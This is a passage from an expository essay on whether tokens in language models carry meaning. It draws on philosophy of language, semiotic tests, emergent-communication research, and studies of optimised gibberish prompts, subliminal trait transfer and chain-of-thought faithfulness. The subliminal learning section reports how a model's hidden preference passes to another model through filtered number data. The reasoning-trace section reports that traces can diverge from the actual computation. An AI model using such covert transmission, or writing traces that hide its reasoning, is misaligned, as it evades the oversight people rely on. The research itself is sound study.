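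A drawback of this reply is that it leads to what philosophers call holism. If the meaning of "and" depends on the sentences around it, and their meanings depend on further sentences, then the whole language gets its meaning at once.

### Does every change alter every meaning?

Each training step adjusts many of a model's weights, the numbers that training sets. If every relation between words counts towards meaning, as strict holism holds, each step seems to give every word a new meaning. The same problem would arise for people. Two speakers rarely have exactly the same vocabulary, so they would almost never mean the same thing by any word, and it would be hard to explain how they understand each other.

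One answer is that speakers' meanings need only be similar, but the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that any two things are similar in some respect, so a holist has to specify which respect matters. Grindrod and colleagues propose comparing a word's relations to other words and ignoring its exact coordinates. Rotating the whole vector space about its origin can change every word's coordinates, but it keeps all the distances between words the same, so on their proposal it changes no meanings.

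They tested how stable these relations are by building a count model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words, and then adding a Hemingway story of just under 1,500. "Know" occurs 1,405 times in Stein and 3 times in Hemingway. Its similarity to "understand" moved from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and it kept the same nearest neighbours in the same order. But the nearest neighbours of "glass" changed from "chandeliers" and "prisms" to "saucer" and "waiter". Stein uses "glass" twice, while Hemingway uses it five times in his story, which is set in a café.

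The pattern was similar in a larger test with Word2vec, a small neural network that learns one vector per word. One copy was trained on about 143 million words of Wikipedia, and another on the same text plus the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Adding the encyclopedia noticeably changed the neighbours of "atomism", which is rare in the Wikipedia sample, but barely affected those of "can".

So a small change to the system can alter all the numbers without changing the neighbours of a frequently used word, which is a good answer to the strict version of the objection. The tests didn't involve transformers, though, and "hot" could keep "cold" as a near neighbour while the inferences it supports changed. There is also no agreed threshold for how similar two meanings must be, though Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication may succeed by degrees. For example, you and I might mean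 slightly different things by "peas" and not notice until I say I like them and you serve marrowfat peas, which I don't like.

### Left and right in two villages

Relying only on relative position also makes it harder to determine what words mean, because the same pattern of relations between them may fit the world in more than one way. Even the AND gate, which outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high, can be interpreted in two ways. It computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if low voltage does, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

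The same thing can happen with words. Imagine a village where every house has a wall with a door and a window. On 100 walls the door is on the left, and on another 100 it's on the right. The villagers write two true sentences about each wall, using only the four sentences below. In a second village with the same houses, people swap the meanings of "left" and "right".

| Sentence | Order on the wall in the first village, from left to right | Order on the wall in the second village, from left to right |
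|---|---|---|
| "The door is left of the window" | Door, window | Window, door |
| "The window is right of the door" | Door, window | Window, door |
| "The window is left of the door" | Window, door | Door, window |
| "The door is right of the window" | Window, door | Door, window |

Each sentence occurs 100 times in each village's records. In both, "left" occurs 200 times, with "door" as the subject in half of the cases and "window" in the other half. Every co-occurrence count is therefore the same. The inferences are also the same, since "The door is left of the window" implies "The window is right of the door" in both villages. If the records list the sentences in the same order, two models trained from the same starting weights, one on each village's text, would end up identical. Yet the sentence "The door is left of the window" is true of any given wall in one village and false of it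 in the other.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's English*, a language with English syntax but very different meanings, is a broader case of the same kind. It's easier to doubt because they have to assume that a whole language could keep its statistics through such a change, whereas the counts for doors and windows can be checked by hand.

Real English is far less symmetrical than the villagers' records. Most people write with their right hand, and "right" also means "correct". Swapping "left" and "right" throughout English text would produce "most people write with their left hand" and change the counts. The counts would stay the same only if speakers who used "right" for the left-hand side lived in something like a mirror image of our world and still used "right" to mean "correct" wherever we do. Richer text therefore rules out many alternative interpretations, but not every mirror world that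 would have produced the same text.

A conceptual role theorist could accept that "left" has the same meaning in both villages but a different reference in each. That is coherent, but meaning would then no longer determine which sentences are true. The other option is to include perception and action in a word's role, such as which way a villager turns on hearing "turn left". The philosopher Robert Brandom's "strong inferentialism" is similar, since it counts the situations in which people use a word as well as the inferences between sentences. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that text-only models may fit only "hyper-inferentialism", which leaves those situations out, while models that also process images could fit the strong form. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly holds that even inferentialism has to ground meanings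 in some interaction with the world. In the village example, photographs of the walls would be enough to tell the two sets of records apart.

The history of the text could also settle what "left" means. On the externalist view, each model's "left" means what it meant in the village whose records the model learned from. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's conceptual role. But then part of the meaning of "left" comes from outside the model. Relations within text may give "and" nearly all of its meaning, but they don't determine which side "left" refers to.

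### Which vector is the meaning of "bank"?

Even if a token's place in the system gives it some meaning, a transformer gives the token more than one place. "Bank" has the same input vector in "she sat on the river bank" and "she paid the cheque into the bank", but different activations. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between a word's standing meaning, which stays the same across uses, and what it means on a particular occasion.

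Some philosophers, whom François Recanati calls "meaning eliminativists", think that speakers could do without standing meanings. A language model might work that way if its input vectors were mere placeholders and all the information about meaning came from later layers. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, tested this on RoBERTa-base, an open model from 2019 with 50,265 tokens and 768 numbers in each input vector. They used an algorithm to group nearby input vectors into 200 clusters, before any context could affect them.

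They set aside 74 clusters, mostly of symbols and word fragments. Of the rest, they list 67 as clear examples of grouping by meaning, including clusters for musical terms, family relations and smells. They then compared the clusters with ratings that people had given to words. In the cluster containing "horrible", "disgusting" and "terrible", about 79% of the 340 rated words score below 4 for pleasantness on a scale that runs to 9, compared with 18% of all rated words in the vocabulary. Random sampling would almost never produce the distributions of pleasantness scores found in 27 clusters, or the distributions of concreteness scores (how far a word refers to something perceptible) found in 60.

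This is strong evidence that the input vectors aren't blank placeholders. Grindrod and Grindrod go further and conclude that language models need a store of word meanings to understand text. The clusters don't establish that, because a vector can contain information that the later layers don't use. To find out whether they use it, researchers would have to change that information and see what happened to the model's output. It's also unclear where knowledge of words ends and knowledge of the world begins. One cluster groups "Trump", "Obama" and "Putin", and most people would say that being a politician is a fact about those men, not part of what their names mean.

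Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, argues that the transformer suggests a distinct theory of meaning, in which words have standing meanings that context reshapes. This fits "play" quite well, since a child's play and a theatre play are related. It fits "bank" less well, because linguists usually treat the river bank and the bank that lends money as two words that happen to share a spelling. The model has one input vector for both, so that vector can't be the standing meaning of either word and is closer to an entry for the spelling.

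The activations seem a better candidate because they can separate the two words, but they have problems too. Each layer produces a different activation, and nothing obvious marks one of them as the meaning. An activation also carries information about other words, as when the vector at "cabinet" reflects that the phrase is about keys. Most importantly, a model that reads from left to right may not have enough information to identify the sense of "bank" when it reaches the word. In "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed on Sunday", the activations at "bank" are identical, because attention can't use later words and the text up to that point is the same. The difference between the two senses can appear only in the activations at later words. RoBERTa, which uses the words on both sides, doesn't have this limitation.

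Neither vector, then, is the word's meaning in every case. This needn't surprise a conceptual role theorist, since a role isn't a list of numbers. The psycholinguist Jeffrey Elman, whom Piantadosi and Hill cite, held that a word's meaning is the effect it has on other mental states. In a model, the meaning of "bank" would then be how it changes the activations and predictions that follow, and those changes would differ beside "river" and beside "cheque". But "bank" also makes a rhyme with "tank" more likely in a poem, and few people would count that as part of its meaning. The theory still needs a way to decide which of a word's effects belong to its meaning.

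## Which tests separate a sign from a mark that only has effects?

A sign is a form tied to a content for those who use it, and a token can affect a language model without being one. If someone accidentally types "The keys to x the cabinet", the stray "x" changes the model's activations at every later position, and therefore its next-word probabilities, but nobody would say that the "x" means anything. Better evidence than an effect alone would be a pattern in the effects that is hard to explain unless the token has a content.

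Saussure hoped for a general science of signs that would cover rites, rules of politeness and naval signals as well as language (Paskaleva, 2024, *Pre-structuralist semiology*). Some of the tests below come from linguists who took up that project, and others from philosophers and from researchers who train software agents to invent codes. The older tests predate language models by decades and need some adapting to apply to tokens.

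### Swapping and negating

The Danish linguist Louis Hjelmslev made the commutation test central to his theory of language in the 1940s. In this test, a linguist replaces one form with another and checks whether the content changes. Replacing "b" with "p" turns "bat" into "pat", so the difference between the two sounds matters in English. Saying "bat" in a deeper voice doesn't change the content, so pitch doesn't matter in the same way. Later structuralists used the test outside language, as when Roland Barthes applied it to fashion magazines to find which changes to a garment change what it signifies.

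Passing this test once isn't enough to show that a mark is a sign, because "b" makes a difference to a word's content without having any content of its own. *Meaning to Form* (Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues, 2019) describes the combination of meaningless units into meaningful ones as a basic feature of language. Repeating the exchange in different words helps to tell signs from marks that only have effects. Adding "s" to "key", "cabinet" or "porter" changes the meaning from one thing to several each time. Exchanging "b" for "p" turns "bat" into "pat" and "bin" into "pin", but the two changes in meaning have nothing in common.

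Even so, the boundary is blurry. Many English words that begin with "gl", such as "glimmer", "glisten" and "gleam", have to do with light. Pimentel and colleagues measured links between sound and meaning with mutual information, *I*(*W*; *V*) = *H*(*W*) − *H*(*W* | *V*), which is how much knowing a word's meaning *V* reduces uncertainty about its sounds *W*. They found a small but statistically significant link in 87 of 106 languages. A token that is only part of a word might therefore carry a little meaning without being a sign itself.

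One can run a commutation test on a model by replacing a token in many prompts and comparing the model's answers. If "drawer" replaces "cabinet" in a prompt that says the keys are in the cabinet, the model should give a different answer about where the keys are and the same answer about who left them there. Replacing a token that has only a functional role might instead switch the reply into another language or change every answer in unrelated ways.

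Stability across contexts is a natural addition to this test, since a dictionary-maker also looks for a content that fits many occurrences. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) discuss a numerical version, called context independence, in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. Suppose agents use the invented word "zub" for 80% of the red things they describe, and 90% of its uses are for red things. The concept red then scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and context independence is the average of such scores over all concepts. The measure penalises synonyms, because two words for red would split its occurrences. An ambiguous word like "bank" would also do badly, even though it is meaningful. Nor does stability show that something has meaning, since a password works the same way every time but means nothing to the login system.

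The synonym replacement test goes back to Leibniz, who held that two terms are the same if one can replace the other without changing the truth of a statement. To apply it to a model's token, the tester replaces the token with a near-synonym and, as a control, with an unrelated word that is about equally common. If the token works through its meaning, the synonym should preserve the effect and the unrelated word should not. A password doesn't work through its meaning, so "girasol", Spanish for "sunflower", fails to open an account whose password is "sunflower". If any word preserves the effect, the token is probably only filling a space. Few synonyms match exactly in tone or rhyme, so the test works better for comparing many words than for judging one.

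The test of combining a token with negation relies on compositionality, the principle, usually credited to Gottlob Frege, that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. "The keys aren't in the cabinet" should make a model less likely to answer "in the cabinet" when asked where the keys are. If "cabinet" works only as a cue, it will make that answer more likely with or without the negation. A model that handles negation badly would fail the test for every word, so the tester needs to try ordinary words first. The test also doesn't suit some meaningful words. "Hello" has no sensible negation, and words that have lost their older content through grammaticalization, like "going" in "it's going to rain", mostly do a grammatical job.

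### Readers, spots and bus bells

*Not Minds, but Signs* (Picca, 2025) lists the three parts of a sign in the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory as the sign itself, the object it refers to, and the "interpretant", which is the effect or understanding it produces. This suggests testing a token by showing the text to people, or to models from other families, and checking whether they independently arrive at the same content. If the token acts only as a trigger in one model's weights, the other readers should not agree on its content.

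Picca would give uptake more weight than the other tests, because he holds that a model's outputs gain significance only when readers interpret them. But readers can see meaning where there is none, as when an ant's trail happens to look like a sentence. They can also guess a missing word from its neighbours, so a second group should read the same text without the token to show how much of the agreement comes from the surrounding words. A token that fails the test may still be a sign, since a diary in cipher is meaningful even if only its owner can read it.

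Peirce also sorted signs by how they relate to their objects. An icon resembles its object, as a map resembles a country. An index has a real connection to its object, often a causal one, as a weathercock has to the wind. A symbol depends on a habit or convention, as the word "wind" does. If a model printed one dot for each item it had counted, the row of dots would be an icon of the total. A token that tended to appear when the model was nearly out of space would be an index of the lack of space. The word "keys" is a symbol because convention links it to keys.

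A researcher can test which kind a token is by changing its supposed object and checking whether the token changes too. If dots stand for items, adding an item should add a dot. If a token indicates that the model is running out of space, allowing more space should make the token appear later. The distinction matters because an index needs only a causal connection to its object, so a token can reliably indicate something in the computation without the model using it to say anything.

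The philosopher Paul Grice drew a similar line in 1957 between natural and non-natural meaning. "Those spots mean measles" describes natural meaning. If the patient turns out not to have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. Three rings on a bus bell have non-natural meaning, because they mean that the bus is full even if the conductor rings by mistake when half the seats are empty.

Grice's distinction between natural and non-natural meaning suggests looking at what happens when a token appears without its usual cause. Suppose "wait" usually appears in a model's reasoning just after an arithmetic mistake. If the model also goes back to look for a mistake when "wait" follows a correct step, the token has acted as a false alarm. If "wait" makes no difference to what follows, it's more like a spot that happens to accompany measles. Going back to look for a mistake would be only partial evidence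 of non-natural meaning, because a smoke alarm also causes people to look for a fire. Grice also required that someone intend an audience to recognise their intention, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say no model can do. Philosophers who study mental content put more weight on the possibility of error, which they call misrepresentation.

### What word counts can't show

Another approach is to count tokens. 1a3orn (2025) suggests in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* that if a model has developed a new language for thinking, its word frequencies should follow the Zipf-Mandelbrot law, as those of human languages do. Under this law, the word at rank *r* has frequency *f*(*r*) = *C*/(*r* + *b*)^*a*, where *C*, *a* and *b* are constants that vary with the text. In the simplest case, *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the most common,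 and the tenth occurs a tenth as often.

Passing this test is weak evidence of meaning, because random typing passes it too, as the psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1957. Imagine a monkey at a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar, who hits all 27 keys equally often. Each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer, so the frequency of an *L*-letter word is proportional to 1/27^*L*. Each extra letter also multiplies the number of possible words by 26, so the rank of an *L*-letter word grows roughly as 26^*L*. Together these give

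*f*(*r*) ∝ *r*^(−ln 27 / ln 26) ≈ *r*^(−1.01).

The real curve has steps because all words of the same length tie, but its overall slope is almost exactly that of the simplest version of the law.

More generally, passing a word-frequency test doesn't show that a text is meaningful. Shuffling all the words of a novel produces nonsense but leaves every frequency unchanged. A language model trained on human text could also keep a human-looking distribution long after some of its words had stopped working as words. Failing the test is slightly more informative, but a short text about one subject may fail because it repeats a few terms.

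### Signals that nobody uses

Researchers who train agents to invent codes have had to solve a similar problem, because the symbols start with no meaning and no dictionary lists the meanings they acquire. Lowe and colleagues say communication requires both positive signalling, where a message depends statistically on what the sender observes or does, and positive listening, where some message changes what the receiver does.

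One experiment shows that an agent can signal even when no other agent uses its messages. Two agents saw a table of payoffs, exchanged messages and then each chose an action. The researchers measured signalling as the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action, which averaged 0.202 in games with two actions each. The messages seemed to indicate what the agent was about to do. But when the researchers trained agents that received random messages in place of the real ones, the figure was still 0.198, even though no agent could have learned anything from the messages it received.

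Altering a message had almost no influence on the other agent in 89% of the two-action games and over 99% of the eight-action games. The correlation between an agent's message and its own action was a by-product of the network's design. Each agent computed both from the same internal layers, so information about the action leaked into the message. When separate networks computed the two, the measured correlation fell to 0.028.

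The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also notes that an informative message doesn't guarantee communication, because the receiver may ignore it. For a language model, the earlier part of a text can count as the sender and the later computation as the receiver. A human observer might learn a lot about the problem the model is working on from a token that has no effect on the answer. Researchers who study reasoning traces therefore sometimes plant an error in a trace and check whether it carries through to the answer.

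Deleting a message is a poor test of listening. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input, so performance may drop when a message disappears even if it contained nothing useful. Replacing it with another message that the sender might well have sent is a safer test.

Listening doesn't establish meaning either. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it a "relatively weak demand", and the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) makes it weaker still by counting a receiver as listening even if it processes a message and then disregards it. The stray "x" in the prompt about keys would probably pass the listening test under that definition.

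Andreas, Dragan and Klein proposed a more demanding standard, which brings in what the listener believes. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, wanted to translate the lists of numbers that trained agents send each other into English. They had no bilingual texts, so they treated two messages as meaning the same if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world. If *x*ₐ is what the speaker sees, *x*_b what the listener sees and *z* the message, the listener's belief is

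β(*z*, *x*_b) = *p*(*x*ₐ | *z*, *x*_b) ∝ *p*(*z* | *x*ₐ) *p*(*x*ₐ, *x*_b).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much the belief produced by one message differs from the belief produced by another, and is zero when the two beliefs are identical. The best translation is the message with the lowest average divergence from the original across the situations where speakers would use the original.

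A message that makes the listener act correctly can also give them a false belief. In an example from the paper, the speaker can describe three shapes only as having "few" or "many" sides, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target. The hexagon is large, but the other many-sided shape is small, so the listener can't tell from "many" which lever to pull. The only few-sided shape is large, so if the speaker says "few" for a hexagon, the listener will pull the right lever but wrongly believe that the target has few sides.

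If the three shapes are equally likely, a listener who hears "many" assigns the hexagon a probability of one half. The divergence between this belief and the one that "hexagon" produces is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. The divergence for "few" is infinite, because "few" rules the hexagon out. Andreas and colleagues choose "many", since they want people to understand the agents and not just to cooperate with them. They also prove that this choice loses little reward in idealised games, where a divergence of at most *D* lowers a rational listener's expected reward by at most √(2*D*), on a scale from 0 to 1.

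To test whether a token in a model's text means the same as a proposed paraphrase, one could ask the model a range of questions about the situation after each. Matching answers would be better evidence than a matching next word. But this treats the model's answers as its beliefs, which a sceptic will dispute. Natural signs can also meet the standard of producing matching beliefs, because smoke and a shout of "Fire!" may lead someone to much the same belief.

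| Test | Result if the token means something | Result if it only has a role |
|---|---|---|
| Commutation | The same exchange changes the content in the same way in many prompts | The exchange has effects with no content in common |
| Stability | One content, or a few that context can explain, fits most occurrences | No content fits, or the effect is as fixed as a password's |
| Synonym | A synonym preserves the effect and an unrelated word doesn't | Both preserve it, or neither does |
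| Negation and grammar | "Not" reverses the token's contribution | The effect is the same with or without "not" |
| Uptake | Independent readers find the same content | Only the original model responds |
| Icon, index or symbol | The model uses a resemblance or convention to convey something | The token is at most an index |
| Natural or non-natural meaning | The token can be wrong | A stray occurrence only weakens a correlation |
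| Word frequencies | They follow the Zipf-Mandelbrot law | They may follow it anyway |
| Signalling and listening | Both are present | One or both may be present |
| Same belief | A paraphrase leads to the same beliefs | Another token may cause the same action without the same beliefs |

### Prompts that look like gibberish

Computers can search for strings that make a model produce a chosen text. The results often look like gibberish, which makes them a good case for these tests. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B, an open model, continue exactly as it had after a passage from Wikipedia. The search starts with ten tokens and repeatedly replaces one of them with whichever candidate makes that continuation most probable. One of the prompts it found starts with "pulls proper Ryan", includes "critics"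 and ends with an opening quotation mark. The model continues it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing."

The researchers first removed tokens one at a time, as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73% of the 208 prompts, by an average of 2.6 of their ten tokens. In the film prompt, they could remove "proper" but not "critics" or the quotation mark. They could almost never remove the last token of a prompt, which usually fitted the start of the continuation as naturally as in ordinary text.

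Rakotonirina and colleagues then exchanged each remaining token for each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the model's training text. About 76% of tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. The average was 303 substitutes but the median only 15, so a minority of tokens, which they call "fillers", were extremely easy to replace. The substitutes for fillers were often digits or pieces of names with no meaning in common, so fillers fail the synonym test, even though removing one changes the output.

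Other tokens, called "key tokens", had few substitutes, and those tended to be related in meaning to the token they replaced. "Irish" could stand in for "Ireland", and "Iran" for "Tehran". Neither pair is synonymous, and some substitutes were stranger, such as "subsequently" for "change". Still, so many of the substitutes were related in meaning to the original that meaning probably helped determine which words worked.

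Some exchanges also pass the commutation test clearly. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one prompt changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". Among the exchanges that altered a single word of the continuation, about 3% of the total, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the original token. This tendency is real but modest, and it comes from a small selection of cases.

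The evidence from grammar is harder to interpret. Shuffling the tokens ruined the continuations even when the last token stayed in place, so the prompts' effect doesn't depend only on which tokens they contain. But order also matters in a password, which has no grammar, and nothing in the prompts resembles English syntax. Adding "not" before "Phoenix" in a prompt would be a better test.

As for uptake, the tokens that the four researchers labelled as important had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for those they labelled as replaceable. However, they could see the continuation while labelling, so they were explaining the prompts rather than reading them. Earlier work also found that such prompts often work on models other than the one used in the search, which suggests that their effects don't depend entirely on the quirks of one model's weights.

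Normal English provides the most useful comparison. When the researchers pruned the original Wikipedia passages in the same way, they could remove an average of 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation, even though those words meant something to the people who wrote and read them. Removing a token therefore shows whether the model needed it to produce a particular output, and a word can fail that test for reasons unrelated to its meaning.

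### Numbers that pass on a love of cats

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators, and a student model trains on the remaining replies. When asked for its favourite animal, the student may reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

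The teacher's numbers meet the conditions for both signalling and listening, because they depend on its preference for cats and training on them changes what the student does. If those conditions were enough for meaning, the numbers would mean something about cats. But the mechanism suggests that the content of the numbers has nothing to do with that change. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed vector to the teacher's activations. In the teacher, the vector makes talk of cats more likely and also happens to alter the choice of numbers. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar vector, and so also acquires the preference for cats.

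To check this, Blank and colleagues reset the student's activations along the learned vector to their values before training, which removed more than half of the effect. They also gave teachers random vectors. Students learned these too but acquired no recognisable trait, so the same process works when there's no content to pass on.

Another model would represent cats with a different vector, which would have different side effects on numbers. That would explain why Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer largely required teacher and student to share a starting model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar limit for a skill. In one set-up, a teacher that had learned to count letters wrote ordinary answers, and training on them raised the accuracy of a student with the same starting model by 32.5 points, to 59.8%. A student built on a different model scored 9.5%, about the same as its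 control.

More recent experiments have found some transfer between different models, so a shared starting point isn't necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the starting weights and the training data of small Pythia models separately. When teacher and student began as the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% did, and the median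 gain among them was 0.8 points.

Other readers therefore pick up little, and people see only random numbers. The effect also varies with context. Nief and colleagues trained one student model to prefer wolves, with its standard opening instruction present. It mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers with that instruction and 13% without it, compared with 9% before any training. They concluded that the effect is an artefact of LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, because the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues found it after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA isn't essential, though it may still affect how strong the transfer is.

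Someone who thinks the numbers are a code could argue that every code needs a shared codebook, and that the shared starting model serves as one here. Two spies can exchange meaningful numbers that nobody else understands, but the order of those numbers usually matters because they spell something out. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher's replies began with each number, then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. This removed any relation between one number and the next, yet the new sequences still produced between 40 and 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models. In the OLMo models they produced only 5 to 36%, so something beyond simple frequencies matters there.

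Those random sequences also provide a version of Grice's test. No model with the teacher's preference wrote them, but students trained on them still acquired that preference to some degree. It makes more sense to compare the numbers to spots painted on a healthy patient, which look like measles but are not a false statement, than to a message about their author, which would be false here. Even the painted spots are slightly more like a message than the numbers are, because they work by making a doctor believe something about the patient, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the student forms any belief about its teacher.

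## Does a reasoning trace work through what its words mean?

Language models usually do better on hard problems when they write a reasoning trace, which reads like a person's working, before answering. This may be because later steps use the content of earlier ones, as a pupil who has written "carry 2" adds 2 in the next column. But a trace also gives the model more positions to compute at and makes the text resemble the worked solutions in the training data, and either of these could improve the answer regardless of what the words mean. To find out how much the content matters, researchers have replaced traces with rows of dots, deleted their words, changed their numbers, and trained models on the working for a different problem.

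### Dots instead of words

The 3SUM task is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In 2024 Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained transformers on a version of it with repeated filler tokens, such as dots, in place of a reasoning trace. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filler worked almost as well as a written trace that split the task into independent parts, but didn't seem to replace a trace in which each step builds on the last.

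Filler tokens such as dots suit problems with independent parts because a transformer can work on those parts in parallel. For example, a list of ten numbers contains 120 different sets of three, and checking one set doesn't require the result for any other. Each dot adds a position where the model computes an activation in every layer, so *k* dots add *k* × *L* activations in a model with *L* layers. The dots don't have to mean anything, because attention can bring numbers from the list to their positions. The model can then check different sets at different dots at the same time and collect the results at the position that produces the answer.

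More dots don't allow a longer chain of dependent steps, though. Each layer uses only the results of the layers below it, so a chain from the question to the answer can pass through at most *L* layers. Writing down a result gets around this limit because the written token goes back in at the bottom of the network, and the next step can use all *L* layers again. Writing *n* tokens therefore allows a chain of up to roughly *n* × *L* layers. Column multiplication relies on such a chain, because each column needs the carry from the one before.

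Later tests gave filler to existing models. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, with smaller models benefiting most. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), 50 dots raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3, a large open model, from 21.1 to 24.1% on questions that require recalling two facts and adding them. Fifty counting tokens raised the accuracy of Kimi K2, another large model, from 27.3 to 35.6%. Filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer. That fits the explanation, because computation at positions before the question can't use anything in it.

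Filler words can affect a model's performance differently depending on what kind of words they are, so the number of positions they add is not all that matters. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every type of filler helped Qwen3-235B with a variable-counting task, only some types helped with multiplication, and none helped with arithmetic. The newer Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of the multiplication problems right. Fibonacci numbers as filler added 1.5 points, but lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced its accuracy to nearly zero. The paper suggests that some filler shifts the model into a different mode of behaviour. A list of fruits, for instance, might lead it to produce more fruits.

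Part of the benefit of an ordinary trace may come from the extra token positions, so better accuracy alone doesn't show that the model uses the trace's content. But filler tokens helped less than a written trace in these tests, and they can't supply the carries in a long multiplication.

### Numbers as variables

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, tested which parts of a written trace a model needs. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on two tasks that involve long chains of dependent steps. One was multiplying numbers with several digits. The other was finding the path through a grid of numbers, moving only right or down, that has the largest total. Dynamic programming solves the grid problem by working out the best total for each cell from the cells above it and to its left:

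best(*i*, *j*) = number(*i*, *j*) + max(best(*i* − 1, *j*), best(*i*, *j* − 1)).

A trace for this task is just the grid of best totals. If the first row of the input starts with 15 and 5 and the second with 41 and 61, the best totals are 15 and 20 in the first row and 56 and 117 in the second, where 117 is 61 + max(20, 56).

Without a trace, the model started to struggle with multiplication when both numbers had three digits, and it failed completely on larger ones. With a trace, it was almost always right. The researchers deleted the words from the traces, so that "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2" became "3*8 4 2". Models trained on the stripped traces did about as well as those trained on the full traces, and sometimes better.

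That doesn't show that "carry" had no meaning in the full version. The layout never changes, so the position of the 2 already marks it as the carry, and a reader who knows the layout can follow the short version too. Ordinary English also contains a lot that a model can do without, as the pruned Wikipedia passages showed.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced the digits themselves. They stored the result of each small multiplication in a vector of 20 numbers, ten for the digit and ten for the carry, with a 1 marking the value in each group and 0 everywhere else. Accuracy on multiplication was almost the same as with the full trace, but it fell by 9% on 4 × 5 grid problems. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) similarly trains models to reason in abstract tokens that aren't words of any human language.

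This compression had a limit. When the researchers merged pairs of neighbouring cells in a 5 × 5 grid, the model had to do up to three comparisons and additions between one stored value and the next. It still handled one- and two-digit values, but its accuracy on larger values fell to nearly zero. The content could therefore take another form, but the model still needed to record results often enough.

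The most informative experiment changed a value in the middle of a trace. To work out 8493 × 7, the model first multiplies 3 by 7 and writes digit 1, carry 2. It then calculates the next column as 9 × 7 + 2 = 65, writes digit 5 and continues until it reaches 59451. The researchers changed the first carry to 4, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model then calculated the next column as 9 × 7 + 4 = 67, wrote digit 7 and reached 59471.

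In 7,383 of 9,999 such trials on multiplication, the output exactly matched a simulation of the method. This is a clear result for a commutation test. In those trials, exchanging one numeral for another changed the rest of the calculation by the amount arithmetic requires, whereas a stray "x" would have no such pattern of effects.

The researchers call about half of the failures shortcut errors. In one case they changed a carry from 0 to 9 in the working for 7967 × 1000. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still gave the right product, so it did not use its column-by-column working for the result. It apparently copied 7967 and added zeros.

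The model in these experiments had trained on thousands of traces with exactly this layout, which would have encouraged it to rely on each number. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) studied nine open models without such training, giving them only three worked examples in the prompt. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a value from the activations, at each position. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe before the trace began recovered *B* in 50.5% of cases and *A* in 17.9%. During the trace, both figures rose to at least 97%.

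This is evidence that the model computed the answer while writing the trace rather than beforehand. Kudo and colleagues tested this by replacing activations with those from a different problem. Replacing them at "B = 2 + 3" in the trace changed the value the model then wrote for *B*. Replacing them at the same equation in the question had almost no effect in most Qwen models and a weak effect in the other families. Because this method changes activations rather than words, it gives less direct evidence about the tokens than altering the carries does.

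The results are more mixed for freer text. Puduppully and colleagues cite 2023 work by Tamera Lanham and others in which cutting short or corrupting a model's own trace often left its answer unchanged, though how often depended on the task. A model that can solve a problem without a trace may make little use of the one it writes.

### Working from the wrong maze

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, removed the link between trace and problem altogether. Their task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. For the traces they used A*, a standard search algorithm, which keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the cell *n* with the lowest value of

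*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*).

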